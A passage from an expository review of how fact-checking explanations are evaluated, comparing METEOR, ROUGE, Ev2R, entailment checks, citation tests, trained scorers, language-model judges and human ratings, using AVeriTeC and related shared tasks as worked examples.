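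These are extreme cases, and a real paraphrase would probably reuse "emissions" or "2017". But word-overlap metrics are an unusually bad fit for fact-checking, because a verdict often depends on a single word or number. One wrong word among 13 may be a small flaw in a summary of a football match, but it could make an explanation of Griffith's claim entirely wrong.

### How AVeriTeC scores an explanation

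AVeriTeC, the dataset that contains Griffith's claim, uses METEOR to score first the evidence and then the explanation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2023, chose METEOR over ROUGE because earlier research had found that METEOR agrees well with human judgments of similarity. They use the version in NLTK, a free language-processing toolkit. *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, by Krishna, uses the formula above by default and returns 0 when nothing matches.

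The dataset has 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators from a commercial company, not journalists, broke each fact-check down into questions and answers, with an average of 2.6 questions per claim. Another annotator, who hadn't seen the article, then chose a verdict from the questions and answers and wrote the explanation. If the two annotators' verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if the verdicts still differed.

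The reference explanation is therefore one person's reading of a few facts. When a second set of annotators redid 100 claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is respectable for such a difficult task, but a different annotator could plausibly have labelled Griffith's claim "supported" and explained why. A system that wrote the same explanation would score lower because it disagreed with the annotator who wrote the reference.

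Before the explanation counts at all, the system's evidence has to pass a test. A program calculates the METEOR score of every generated question-answer pair against every reference pair. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching, to choose the pairing with the highest total:

evidence score = highest total / number of reference pairs

If this score is below 0.25, both the verdict and the explanation score 0. Otherwise, the verdict is marked right or wrong, and the explanation is scored with METEOR against the reference explanation. The AVeriTeC score is the share of all claims with both adequate evidence and the right verdict.

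The principle is sensible, because a correct verdict based on the wrong evidence may be luck. But evidence can pass the cutoff without including the fact that decides the verdict. Griffith's claim has three reference pairs, so a system that found only the 2007 emissions figure, in the annotators' exact words, would score about 0.33 and pass. One that found the figures for 2007 and 2017 would score about 0.67, even though it missed the 2018 rise on which the verdict depends.

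It can also reject good evidence. In one example, two annotators checked a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa. One noted that the country ranked ninth out of 53 in Africa, and the other that people drank 7.1 litres on average. Either could be a valid way to check the claim, but the two answers share almost no words. Across the 100 claims with two sets of human annotations, the average evidence score of one set against the other was only 0.22, which is below the cutoff, so a competent human fact-checker would often fail.

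The baseline system's explanations averaged 0.28 when it had the annotators' evidence and 0.07 when it had to search for evidence itself. Some of the drop may come from worse writing, since it is hard to explain a verdict well from the wrong documents, but much of it must come from explanations that scored 0 because of the cutoff. ChatGPT, which had no search engine, averaged 0.04, which is almost no evidence of how well it explains verdicts.

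An invented answer with the right words also passes because, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge, the metric never checks an answer against its cited source.

### The explanations that lost to shorter ones

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried three models for writing the explanations, apparently all with the annotators' evidence. BART had a METEOR score of 0.28, Vicuna 0.25 and BLOOM 0.23. They then read the output for 20 claims and found Vicuna's explanations "very good". They concluded that Vicuna lost points on METEOR for wordiness, since its explanations averaged 36 tokens and the annotators' averaged 21.

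Length is probably only part of the reason. If m is the number of matched words, h the length of the generated text and r the length of the reference, the formula for F simplifies to:

F = 10m / (h + 9r)

With a 21-word reference, the denominator is 210 for a 21-word explanation and 225 for a 36-word one. If the number of matches stays the same, the extra 15 words lower F by about 7%, which would reduce a score of 0.28 to 0.26. A longer text also has more chances to match something, which should raise its score, but the extra words can break the matches into more chunks and increase the penalty.

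Another likely reason is that the researchers had fine-tuned BART on thousands of AVeriTeC's explanations, so it had learned how the dataset's annotators write, whereas Vicuna had only seen examples in its prompt. Matching the annotators' style raises a word-overlap score whether or not the reasoning is any better.

Twenty claims is a small sample, and the researchers did the reading themselves, knowing the scores' purpose and possibly which model had written each explanation. Still, this is one of the few comparisons of METEOR scores for fact-checking explanations with the explanations themselves, and the metric's ranking didn't match the readers' impression.

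### What people thought of the evidence

In 2024, AVeriTeC became a public competition with about 2,200 test claims. Of the 21 teams, 18 beat the organisers' baseline. The winner, TUDA_MAI, had an AVeriTeC score of 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the baseline. Claims like Griffith's, with the verdict "conflicting evidence", remained hard. The winner scored 0.19 on them and the average system 0.06.

Teams didn't have to submit explanations, so these results concern only verdicts and evidence. They are nevertheless useful here, because the organisers, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, checked METEOR's evidence scores against human ratings. Members of 13 teams rated evidence from other teams' systems on a scale from 1 to 5 for five qualities. After the organisers removed unusable samples and the human-written evidence included as a control, 278 ratings remained. The table gives the rank correlation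 between these ratings and the METEOR-based evidence score, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none:

| Quality rated | Correlation with the evidence score |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the reference evidence | 0.005 |
| Coherence | 0.076 |
| Lack of repetition | 0.117 |
| Consistency | 0.039 |
| Relevance to the claim | 0.008 |

With 278 ratings, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of about 0.1, so even the highest figure is barely distinguishable from zero. This is unsurprising for coherence, which a word count wouldn't be expected to measure, but it is a problem for coverage, because raters were asked how much of the reference evidence the system had found, and the score is supposed to measure that.

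For example, one system checked the claim that Britain's new Highway Code tells drivers to leave five feet when overtaking cyclists. It produced two questions on the subject and answered both with "No answer could be found". This evidence scored highly, presumably because the questions resembled the annotators'.

Another claim was that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. The system's evidence repeated these figures. The reference evidence gave £21,588 and £23,720, a rise of more than £2,000 rather than £500. The system's evidence still scored highly because it differed from the reference only in the numbers.

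The organisers rightly present the teacher case as a failure of the metric, but the human rater apparently missed the contradiction too, giving the evidence 5 out of 5 for coverage and judging the claim "supported". The ratings are therefore an imperfect standard. The raters were competitors working through 30 samples per team, and careless ratings would push any correlation towards zero. That may explain part of the result, though the ratings would have to be very careless to hide a strong relationship completely.

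The scores also failed to reflect whether systems had made things up. The organisers took 20 answers from each of the top four systems, choosing from those that an automatic check hadn't confirmed, and compared them with the documents they cited. All 20 of TUDA_MAI's answers were supported, but only 12 of Dunamu-ml's were. Dunamu-ml had the best evidence score in the competition. (Since the sample came from doubtful cases, its answers as a whole were probably more reliable than this.)

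Several teams noticed that they could raise their scores slightly by submitting the same question more than once. The organisers confirmed this by adding two copies of every question to their baseline's output, which raised its evidence score by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point. Duplicates help because the scoring matches generated pairs to reference pairs one to one. A generated pair may be the best available match for several reference pairs, but each copy can be matched only once. A reference pair with no match counts as 0, so matching it to a duplicate can raise the score.

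### A new metric reverses the ranking

For the 2025 competition, the organisers replaced METEOR with Ev2R, in which a language model judges how many of the facts in the reference evidence a system has found. They also limited teams to models that could run on a single graphics card and check a claim within a minute. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, print the final results under both metrics:

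| System | Old AVeriTeC score (METEOR) | New AVeriTeC score (Ev2R) |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU (winner) | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| yellow flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The organisers' baseline would have beaten every team under the old score, but it tied for last under the new one. The team yellow flash rose from a distant last to third. The verdicts are the same in both columns, so all these changes come from how the two metrics scored the evidence.

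Ullrich and Drchal, who built the winning system, write that the result surprised them. Their system had come third in 2024, and their only major change since then was switching to a smaller language model. They attribute part of their rise to the new scoring and describe the old metric as noisy, citing the trick with duplicates. They also suggest rescoring the 2024 systems with the new metric to find out what scores well on it.

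A reversal like this proves that at least one of the metrics ranks systems badly, but not which one. Some of the reversal also arises because systems tend to do well on the metric their developers had in mind. The teams knew that Ev2R would decide the result and designed their systems accordingly. For example, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) added steps that summarise documents and reword the answers, and kept them because they raised the Ev2R score (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*). The baseline uses a search method that the same team had developed for the 2024 competition, when METEOR still decided the ranking.

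### Copying as a competitor

A simple way to judge a metric is to score a system that doesn't attempt the task. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (Wilder, Kadapala et al., 2025) did this for a related task, in which a system reads a social media post and writes its main claim in a form a fact-checker could use. The organisers used METEOR to score these claims against human-written ones.

The team's "frustratingly easy" baseline returns the post itself, which scored 0.19 on the validation data. Cutting the post off after 100 characters raised the score to 0.24. On the test data, the shortened copy scored 0.23, ahead of the last two of the 17 entries on the leaderboard, while the best entry scored 0.46. On the validation data, the shortened copy also beat one of the team's own systems, which scored 0.229. That system used Llama 3.3 70B to list the possible claims in a post, keep the most important ones,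 combine them and revise the result.

One post gave a US senator's salary as $174,000, showed what it said was Joe Biden's house and added sarcastically that this "seems legit". The team's highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned FLAN-T5, extracted the claim that Biden owns the house in the photo. Another method, in which Llama wrote a claim and then refined it, produced the claim that the house looks too expensive for a senator's salary. Wilder and colleagues considered claims like the second one more useful to a fact-checker, and most people would probably agree, since the sarcasm is the point of the post. Yet over the whole validation set, FLAN-T5 averaged 0.56 and the refining method 0.239, slightly below the 100-character copy.

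The reference for this post was that Biden lives in a large estate bought on a senator's salary. The team considered it poor because it leaves out the amount and the suggestion that he couldn't afford the house. A system that improves on a poor reference doesn't score higher for it, because METEOR and ROUGE measure word overlap with the reference.

Copying also does well when the task is to explain a verdict rather than extract a claim. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020) compares trained models with a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. The reference explanations are the ones journalists wrote for PUBHEALTH, the collection of health claims that Zarharan and colleagues later used.

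| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 29.0 | 10.2 | 24.2 |
| Best trained model | 32.3 | 13.5 | 27.0 |
| Best possible selection of sentences | 39.2 | 14.9 | 32.8 |

On ROUGE-1, the trained model covers only about a third of the distance between the score for copying the opening and the score for choosing sentences perfectly. Journalists often put the main point first, so the opening may sometimes be a fair explanation. But the opening is the same whatever the system's verdict, and copying it involves no reasoning about the claim. A reader who saw only the figure of 32.3 might think the model had learned much more than it had.

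### Tests on explanations

The human ratings in the 2024 competition and the reversal in 2025 both concern METEOR on evidence, so they don't show that the correlations for explanations are equally close to zero. An explanation is a single short text that presents a verdict, while AVeriTeC's evidence is a set of questions and answers that may come from entirely different sources. Two people who explain the same verdict from the same facts should share more words than two people who each choose their own facts.

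The closest evidence on explanations mostly concerns ROUGE. In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, annotators slightly preferred the explanations with the lower ROUGE-1 score. Because ROUGE accounts only for similar words, the researchers also had annotators rate the explanations for problems it can't detect, such as contradicting the claim or the fact-check.

Jolly and colleagues, whose program edits explanations to make them more readable, use ROUGE only to check that the new text hasn't lost important information. They point out that inserting words and paraphrasing necessarily lower the score, even when the meaning stays the same. An edit can also change the meaning with little effect on the score. The ROUGE score would hardly have changed when their system turned the hikers into suspects, a real equivalent of replacing "fell" with "rose".

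Zarharan and colleagues found that giving Vicuna worked examples improved its human ratings but hardly changed its ROUGE-L score. Fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L, but people rated the resulting explanations lower than those produced with worked examples. They rated the journalists' reference explanations lower still, so explanations closer to the references were not obviously better.

METEOR would have avoided some of these problems, since it counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. It would still have given the fine-tuned model a higher score for writing like a journalist. Researchers could test METEOR directly and fairly cheaply by asking people to rate a few hundred explanations without knowing which system wrote them, then comparing the ratings with METEOR scores. They could also include pairs of explanations that differ by one decisive word, to see how often the false version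 scores higher.

### The case for counting words

The main argument for these metrics is practical. Banerjee and Lavie note that automatic scoring is much faster and cheaper than human evaluation, so developers can use it continually while building a system. Anyone who uses the same program and settings also gets the same score. Human raters get tired and disagree, and a language model used as a judge may give a different score if somebody rewords its instructions.

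A metric can also be bad at grading single texts but good at comparing systems, because many of its errors cancel out in an average. In the original METEOR experiments, the correlation with human ratings was 0.33 for individual sentences translated from Chinese, but 0.96 for whole systems, each averaged over 920 sentences. Only seven systems took part, and METEOR scored each sentence against the best match among four reference translations. AVeriTeC has only one reference explanation per claim, so an explanation that is worded differently has no other reference to match.

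Something similar seems to have happened in the 2024 competition. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that the teams at the top of the leaderboard also did well in the human evaluation, with only minor changes in order, though they warn that the sample was small. Their coverage ratings only partly support this. Across the 21 teams, the rank correlation between average coverage and AVeriTeC score is about 0.5, and it is nearly the same for the evidence score alone. This is much higher than the 0.005 for individual pieces of evidence, but there are large exceptions. HUMANE came second with a coverage rating of 2.8, while Factors came last with 3.3. Each team had only about 13 ratings, so some of these differences may be noise.

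Averaging over more claims doesn't remove an error that affects one system more than another. A model that always writes long explanations, or always uses its own wording, loses points on every claim. This probably happened to Vicuna.

In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of research on many kinds of generated text, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) report that automatic metrics are better at identifying weak systems than at separating mediocre ones from good ones. On this evidence, a METEOR score near zero on explanations is worth investigating, because the model may be answering in the wrong language or printing an error message, but a difference of 0.03 between two fluent models is very weak evidence that one explains better than the other.

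The metrics are also more reliable when nobody is competing on them. A developer who uses METEOR privately to check that recent changes didn't break anything has no reason to submit every question three times to raise the score.

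## Scoring explanations by meaning

Two explanations can give the same fact in different numbers. *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-Checking Explanations with Transformers* (Feher, Khered and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about the claim that the Test and Trace programme was testing 330,000 people a day for COVID-19. The fact-checkers' explanation put the real number at around 52,000. A model's explanation gave 366,397 people in a week, which is also about 52,000 a day. METEOR and ROUGE can't match these figures because they only compare words, so researchers have tried to score explanations by meaning.

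Such a score should also catch a fluent explanation that is wrong. Here is one for Griffith's claim, again the author's own:

> US greenhouse gas emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017. An early estimate shows that carbon dioxide emissions fell by a further 3.4% in 2018. The reduction was still under way, so the verdict is supported.

The evidence shows a 3.4% rise in 2018, not a fall. Reversing that one fact led to the wrong verdict; the correct one in AVeriTeC is "conflicting evidence".

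### Looking for contradictions

One approach uses entailment classifiers, which estimate whether one text, if true, makes another true. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* applied them to PUBHEALTH, the collection of health claims. The paper defines three properties of an explanation:

- Strong global coherence: every sentence entails the claim.
- Weak global coherence: no sentence contradicts the claim.
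- Local coherence: no two sentences contradict each other.

The wrong explanation of Griffith's claim has the second and third properties and comes close to having the first, since a fall in emissions entails that the USA reduced them. The correct explanation does worse on the first, because a sentence about what the claim leaves out doesn't entail the claim. None of the three properties involves the evidence, so checking them can't show that the wrong explanation reports a rise as a fall.

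False claims cause a different problem, because a good explanation of a false claim often contradicts it. The researchers treat such contradictions as neutral, so these explanations can satisfy weak coherence but not strong coherence, which still requires entailment. For example, one PUBHEALTH claim is that children who watch at least half an hour of "Peppa Pig" a day are 56% more likely to develop autism. The journalists give a good explanation, that neither the supposed Harvard study nor its author exists, but no part of it entails the claim.

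Five people judged explanations for 25 claims, and three classifiers scored the explanations for the whole test set. The table shows the percentage of explanations with each property, according to the people and to one classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on a varied collection of sentence pairs.

| Explanations by (people / classifier) | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.8 / 2.7 | 98.4 / 87.5 | 65.6 / 54.8 |
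| Model trained on other topics | 53.6 / 0.7 | 88.8 / 84.6 | 58.1 / 50.2 |
| Model trained on PUBHEALTH | 60.4 / 2.5 | 76.8 / 84.0 | 59.3 / 62.4 |

The gap on strong coherence probably arises because people judged an explanation's relevance to the claim in the questionnaire, which is a much looser test than the entailment the classifiers checked for.

The paper's conclusion that classifiers are a reliable substitute for people on the other two properties is too generous. The percentages are similar, but all three classifiers rated the PUBHEALTH-trained model's explanations as more locally coherent than the journalists', while people rated the journalists' as more coherent. People and classifiers also judged different numbers of explanations, so the averages don't show whether they agreed about any particular one.

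Explanations that contain nonsense can also score well on local coherence. In an explanation about hospital care under Obamacare, the PUBHEALTH-trained model wrote, "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage." Nothing else in the explanation contradicts this sentence, perhaps because its meaning is unclear. Conversely, some journalists' explanations list what is true and then what is false, as claims like Griffith's require, and a classifier might mistake this for a contradiction.

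### Comparing facts instead of words

Ev2R, the metric that reversed the ranking in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, compares a system's evidence with reference evidence. As Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, describe it, a language model splits both texts into atomic facts, which are short statements that it can check one at a time. It then calculates:

precision = generated facts that the reference supports / all generated facts

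recall = reference facts that the generated text supports / all reference facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other half of the metric is a classifier that takes the claim and the generated evidence and estimates the probability of the reference verdict. The two halves count equally:

score = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × probability of the reference verdict

The same calculation works for an explanation. Suppose the reference for Griffith's claim contains four facts: the 2007 figure, the 2017 figure, the rise in 2018 and the claim's omission of that rise. The wrong explanation also contains four facts, two of which match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the classifier gives "conflicting evidence" a probability of 0.1, the final score is 0.3, while a correct paraphrase should score close to 1. Ev2R would penalise the error heavily, but the score alone wouldn't show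 which sentence was wrong.

The classifier is included because good evidence can differ from the reference. For example, one claim was that Nigeria receives the fifth-largest amount of money from its diaspora. The reference evidence ranked Nigeria seventh, while a system found a source that ranked it sixth. Both rankings refute the claim, but the comparison of facts counts them as a mismatch. The classifier can partly make up for this, since either ranking should lead to the same verdict.

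Akhtar and colleagues tested Ev2R against the 278 human ratings of evidence from the 2024 competition. The table gives rank correlations with people's judgments of whether the evidence led to the reference verdict, how much of the reference it covered, and how relevant it was.

| Metric | Same verdict | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR, as the competition used it | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
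| METEOR on the whole text | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o without a reference | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ev2R with GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Ev2R with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Ev2R's best result, 0.50, comes mostly from the classifier, which reached about 0.48 alone, while comparing facts alone reached 0.30. A classifier trained to predict verdicts should do well on a question about verdicts. On coverage, which is closer to what comparing facts should measure, the gain over METEOR on the whole text is modest.

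The last two rows suggest that the choice of language model has more than the limited effect Akhtar and colleagues describe. On FEVER, GPT-4o without a reference had a correlation of 0.46 with whether two sets of evidence shared a verdict, compared with 0.37 for Ev2R with GPT-4o, although they write that Ev2R beats the alternatives on every dataset.

The Ev2R paper also tests how the scores change when evidence is deliberately altered. Adding redundant sentences lowered METEOR by 26% and ROUGE by 47% but hardly affected Ev2R's precision and recall. Removing a significant part of the evidence lowered recall by 60%, as it should. Replacing words with synonyms lowered precision and recall by about 11%, so the comparison still depends somewhat on wording.

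None of the eleven reported alterations reverses a fact, which would have been the most relevant test for the wrong explanation. The nearest substitute is VitaminC, a collection that pairs pieces of evidence that differ in a small detail but lead to opposite verdicts. On these pairs, the correlation between the score and whether the verdicts matched was 0.03 for METEOR and 0.28 for Ev2R using GPT-4o. Ev2R is much better than METEOR at detecting such details, but far from reliable.

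### Ev2R for explanations

The organisers of a 2026 competition on claims that combine text with images adopted Ev2R for explanations too. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, replaced ROUGE-1 because they considered it too inflexible for open-ended text. They used the comparison with a reference, with the open model Gemma-3-27B as the judge. The average scores on 352 test claims were:

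| System | Evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANE (winner) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| AIC CTU | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| XxP | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| REVEAL | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| fv | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The two columns rank the systems in almost the same order. That makes sense, because a system that never found a fact can explain it only by guessing or from memory. So the explanation score is little help in judging which system explains best. The organisers would have to give every system the same evidence to find out.

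The wrong explanation of Griffith's claim contains half of the reference facts, so its recall would be 0.5. If the competition scored explanations by recall, as it did evidence, this would be higher than the average of every system except the winner. One score isn't strictly comparable with an average over many claims, but 0.5 wouldn't stand out as a failure. Recall also ignores false additions, so an explanation could include all the reference facts, add an invented one and still score 1.

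Cao and colleagues justify using Ev2R for explanations by its strong agreement with human judgments, but in their own evaluation of evidence, human raters' coverage scores had a rank correlation of 0.50 with each other and only 0.31 with the automatic score. For the winning team's evidence, the correlation with the automatic score was 0.06, partly because the team submitted only text, while some reference evidence included images that raters often thought unnecessary. Ev2R may do better on explanations, since they are text, but the human evaluation covered only evidence.

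### Hiding the citations

Explanations that cite their sources can also be tested by whether a person can work out where the citations belong. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write explanations for 100 political claims. They gave each model the claim, the correct verdict and numbered evidence passages, and told it to cite every passage.

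The researchers then hid all citations to one passage and asked annotators to mark every sentence that should cite it. For example, one claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photo of a sick boy. If the passage said that Facebook doesn't base donations on shares, the annotator should mark the sentence that reports this. Precision is the share of marked sentences that had originally cited the passage, and recall is the share of the original citing sentences that the annotator marked.

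This design lets annotators use the whole explanation as context. An entailment classifier that receives a single sentence, such as "It rose again the next year", has no information about what rose. Language models that received the whole explanation agreed with the human annotators much more closely than the entailment classifiers did.

The researchers also compared evidence that people selected with evidence that the models selected. The table gives F1 scores for human-selected evidence first, then for model-selected evidence.

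| Explanations by | People, one passage per claim | GPT-4, one passage per claim | GPT-4, all passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.40 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that human-selected evidence leads to better citations, and that this becomes clear only when every passage is tested. This fits the results for the two weaker models, but not those for GPT-4's explanations. Human annotators, who checked one passage per claim, preferred the explanations GPT-4 wrote from model-selected evidence. That result reversed when GPT-4 replaced the annotators, still checking one passage per claim, and testing every passage left the gap unchanged. The advantage of human selection therefore depends partly on whether one trusts people or GPT-4 to judge the citations.

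When GPT-4 annotated its own explanations, every citation passed in 31% of those written from human-selected evidence and 9% of those written from model-selected evidence. But the models selected more passages per claim, about 5.1 compared with 3.2, which gave each explanation more chances to fail. If every citation had the same chance of passing, independently of the others, this difference alone would lower the share from 31% to about 15%. For the same explanations from human-selected evidence, the share also varied widely by annotator, from 19% with Mistral to 66% with GPT-3.5.

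The wrong explanation of Griffith's claim would probably score very well on this test. If each sentence cited the relevant evidence and a tester hid the citation to the 2018 estimate, an annotator would immediately see where it went, because only one sentence mentions carbon dioxide, 2018 and 3.4%. A strict annotator might object that the source reports a rise, but the task draws attention to placing the citation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't assess whether an explanation is factually correct. The citation measures at CheckThat! 2026 should be more likely to catch the error because they assess whether a source supports the sentence that cites it.

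### Training a scorer on people's ratings

Feher and colleagues trained models to predict how people would rate an explanation. They collected 2,621 explanations written by other models and had three crowd workers judge whether each one contradicted its source article, contradicted itself or contained information missing from the article, and whether it was convincing. The workers also rated each explanation's overall quality. The researchers then trained a separate version of DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, to predict the answers to each question.

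The best scorers reached a Matthews correlation of around 0.7 for contradiction and hallucination (adding information that isn't in the article). This measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and suits rare errors. The scorers did much worse on convincingness, and using a larger model didn't help. They ranked explanations by overall quality somewhat like people did, but their predicted ratings were no more accurate than always giving the average.

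The figure of 0.7 calls for some caution because it doesn't measure agreement with ordinary crowd workers. The workers who rated an explanation all gave the same answer only 12% to 24% of the time, depending on the question. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time, though the comparison is rough because workers apparently didn't always give a simple yes or no. Some workers rated the same explanation as both self-contradictory and convincing.

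To reduce the noise, Feher and colleagues kept only workers who usually agreed with the others and had ChatGPT break ties on contradiction and hallucination. The scorer therefore learned to predict the opinions of the more consistent workers and, where they tied on those two questions, ChatGPT's. It also had few errors to learn from, since only 135 explanations in the whole collection contradicted themselves and 167 contained a hallucination. The test set of 521 would have had only about 30 of each.

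Still, the scorer that checks for contradictions with the article is one of the methods here most likely to catch the wrong explanation of Griffith's claim. It compares the explanation with its source, and "fell by 3.4%" contradicts "rose by 3.4%". If the convincingness scorer works as intended, it should give the same explanation a high score, because the explanation is convincing.

### Asking a language model to judge

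A language model can judge explanations without being trained on ratings, because a prompt can describe what to look for. Kumar and colleagues built a system that generates arguments for and against a claim before a classifier gives a verdict. They had five language models rate one another's explanations for qualities such as accuracy and logic. Llama's explanations were rated best overall, and classifiers trained on them also gave the most accurate verdicts.

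Similarity to the reference explanations was a much worse guide. BERTScore measures similarity by comparing numbers that represent each word's meaning in context, so it is supposed to recognise paraphrases. On RAW-FC, Gemma's explanations scored 0.24 and Llama's scored 0.04, but classifiers trained on Gemma's explanations gave far less accurate verdicts than those trained on Llama's. This is a point in favour of model judges, though Llama was one of them.

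Planted errors are a harder test. In a bachelor's thesis, Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, had Llama 3.1 8B explain its verdicts on claims from PolitiFact. Marinov then added one to three sentences that were either off topic or relevant but unsupported by the evidence. Four automatic metrics scored the results:

- G-Eval asks a language model for a rating, in this case from 1 to 5.
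- UniEval turns the evaluation into a yes-or-no question for a model trained on such questions.
- FactCC, which Xue and colleagues also used, here checks each sentence against the evidence.
- QAGs turns the explanation into questions and checks whether the evidence gives similar answers.

None of the metrics reliably detected the additions, although UniEval and FactCC showed some sensitivity to them. G-Eval's average score was between 4.7 and 4.9 whether the verdict was right or wrong. A wrong verdict can come with a grounded explanation, so a high average for wrong verdicts is not necessarily a mistake, but such high scores leave little room to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Llama 3.1 8B was also scoring its own explanations here, and a stronger judge might have done better.

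In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested stronger judges on general requests rather than fact-checks. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, they chose the better response or a tie on five criteria, including truthfulness, and wrote down their reasons. Twelve models then made the same comparisons. On truthfulness, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 53%, compared with 28% for always answering "tie". GPT-5 reached 49%. Newer models may agree with people more often.

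Asking judges to write a rationale didn't consistently bring their choices closer to people's. The judges could write rationales that supported their own choices even when people had chosen differently. This resembles Ye and Durrett's finding that explanations tend to fit a model's answer better than they fit the facts. A judge's rationale also explains a verdict, so when someone uses it to check a fact-checking explanation, both may fit their verdicts better than the facts.

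The judges were also biased by features unrelated to quality. They tended to choose whichever response came first, ten of the twelve chose longer responses more often than people did, and most were biased towards responses from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues compared pairs, but a bias towards length could also distort ratings of single explanations. To counter the order and family biases, a developer can swap the order of two explanations and use a judge from another company.

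A strong model would very probably catch the wrong explanation of Griffith's claim if the prompt included the evidence and asked whether each sentence agreed with it. Asking for an overall mark out of five is riskier, because the explanation is clear and mostly correct. Without the evidence, the model would have to recall the 2018 figure from its training.

### How far people agree with each other

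Researchers usually test these methods by comparing them with human ratings, so it matters how consistent the ratings are. Kumar and colleagues had three annotators rate 40 explanations by Llama on five criteria. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 on LIAR-RAW and from 0.07 to 0.21 on RAW-FC. Even for accuracy, which sounds fairly objective, kappa was only 0.30 and 0.13 respectively.

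Kappa can exaggerate disagreement. Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 5. It can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same rating, because chance would then produce a lot of agreement. But the PUBHEALTH study also had low kappas, from 0.24 to 0.48 for journalists' explanations and from 0.06 to 0.17 for those of the model trained on other topics. People may find it especially hard to agree about muddled text.

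Noisy ratings limit how well any metric can appear to do. If two raters are equally reliable and make independent errors, then:

highest possible correlation with one rater = √(correlation between the two raters)

In Cao and colleagues' study, raters' coverage scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 with the raters' scores. Ev2R's 0.31 is therefore a little better than it looks, but noise in the ratings explains only part of the shortfall.

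Another reason agreement with people is a weak standard is that raters can all miss the same error. In the 2024 competition, a rater gave full marks for coverage to evidence with the wrong teachers' salaries. A metric that reproduced this rating would get credit for agreeing with a human. Several tired raters might also miss the error in "fell by a further 3.4%" when it follows a sentence about falling emissions, and so agree perfectly on ratings that are wrong.

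Raters seem to agree more when questions are narrower. When the raters in that competition chose the verdict that the evidence supported, their kappa was 0.73, while their ratings of coverage from 1 to 5 typically varied by more than a point. These measures aren't directly comparable, but it is easier to agree on whether a source reports a rise or a fall than on whether an explanation deserves a 3 or a 4. Testers can avoid the problem by planting errors, because they then know the right answer in advance.

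### Which qualities the scores measure

| Method | Would it catch the false fall in 2018? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No | Part of plausibility |
| Ev2R | It would lower the score | Groundedness, if the reference is itself grounded |
| Citation recovery | Probably not | One part of groundedness, whether citations are in the right place |
| Trained scorer for contradiction or hallucination | Probably | Groundedness |
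| Trained scorer for convincingness | No | Plausibility |
| Model judge | Probably, if it is strong and has the evidence | Plausibility or groundedness, depending on the prompt |
| Human rater | Yes, if the rater checks the evidence | Plausibility or groundedness, depending on the question |

Like METEOR and ROUGE, these methods can't measure faithfulness, because they assess only the text. If a model misread the 2018 rise as a fall and chose "supported" for that reason, the wrong explanation of Griffith's claim would be completely faithful, because it would accurately describe how the model reached its verdict.

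Usefulness also goes unmeasured, although some studies come close to measuring it. Xing and colleagues also asked annotators how well each explanation clarified the claim. But these ratings record whether readers feel helped, and the wrong explanation might score well because it is short, clear and full of figures. Measuring usefulness requires asking readers whether the claim is true, both with and without the explanation, and checking their answers.

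## How explanations change readers' judgments

Readers can give the same answer as a model for different reasons, and experiments often don't separate them. Agreeing with a verdict means giving the same answer, which the reader might have done without the model. Following it means giving that answer because of the model. Judging it well means accepting the verdict when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

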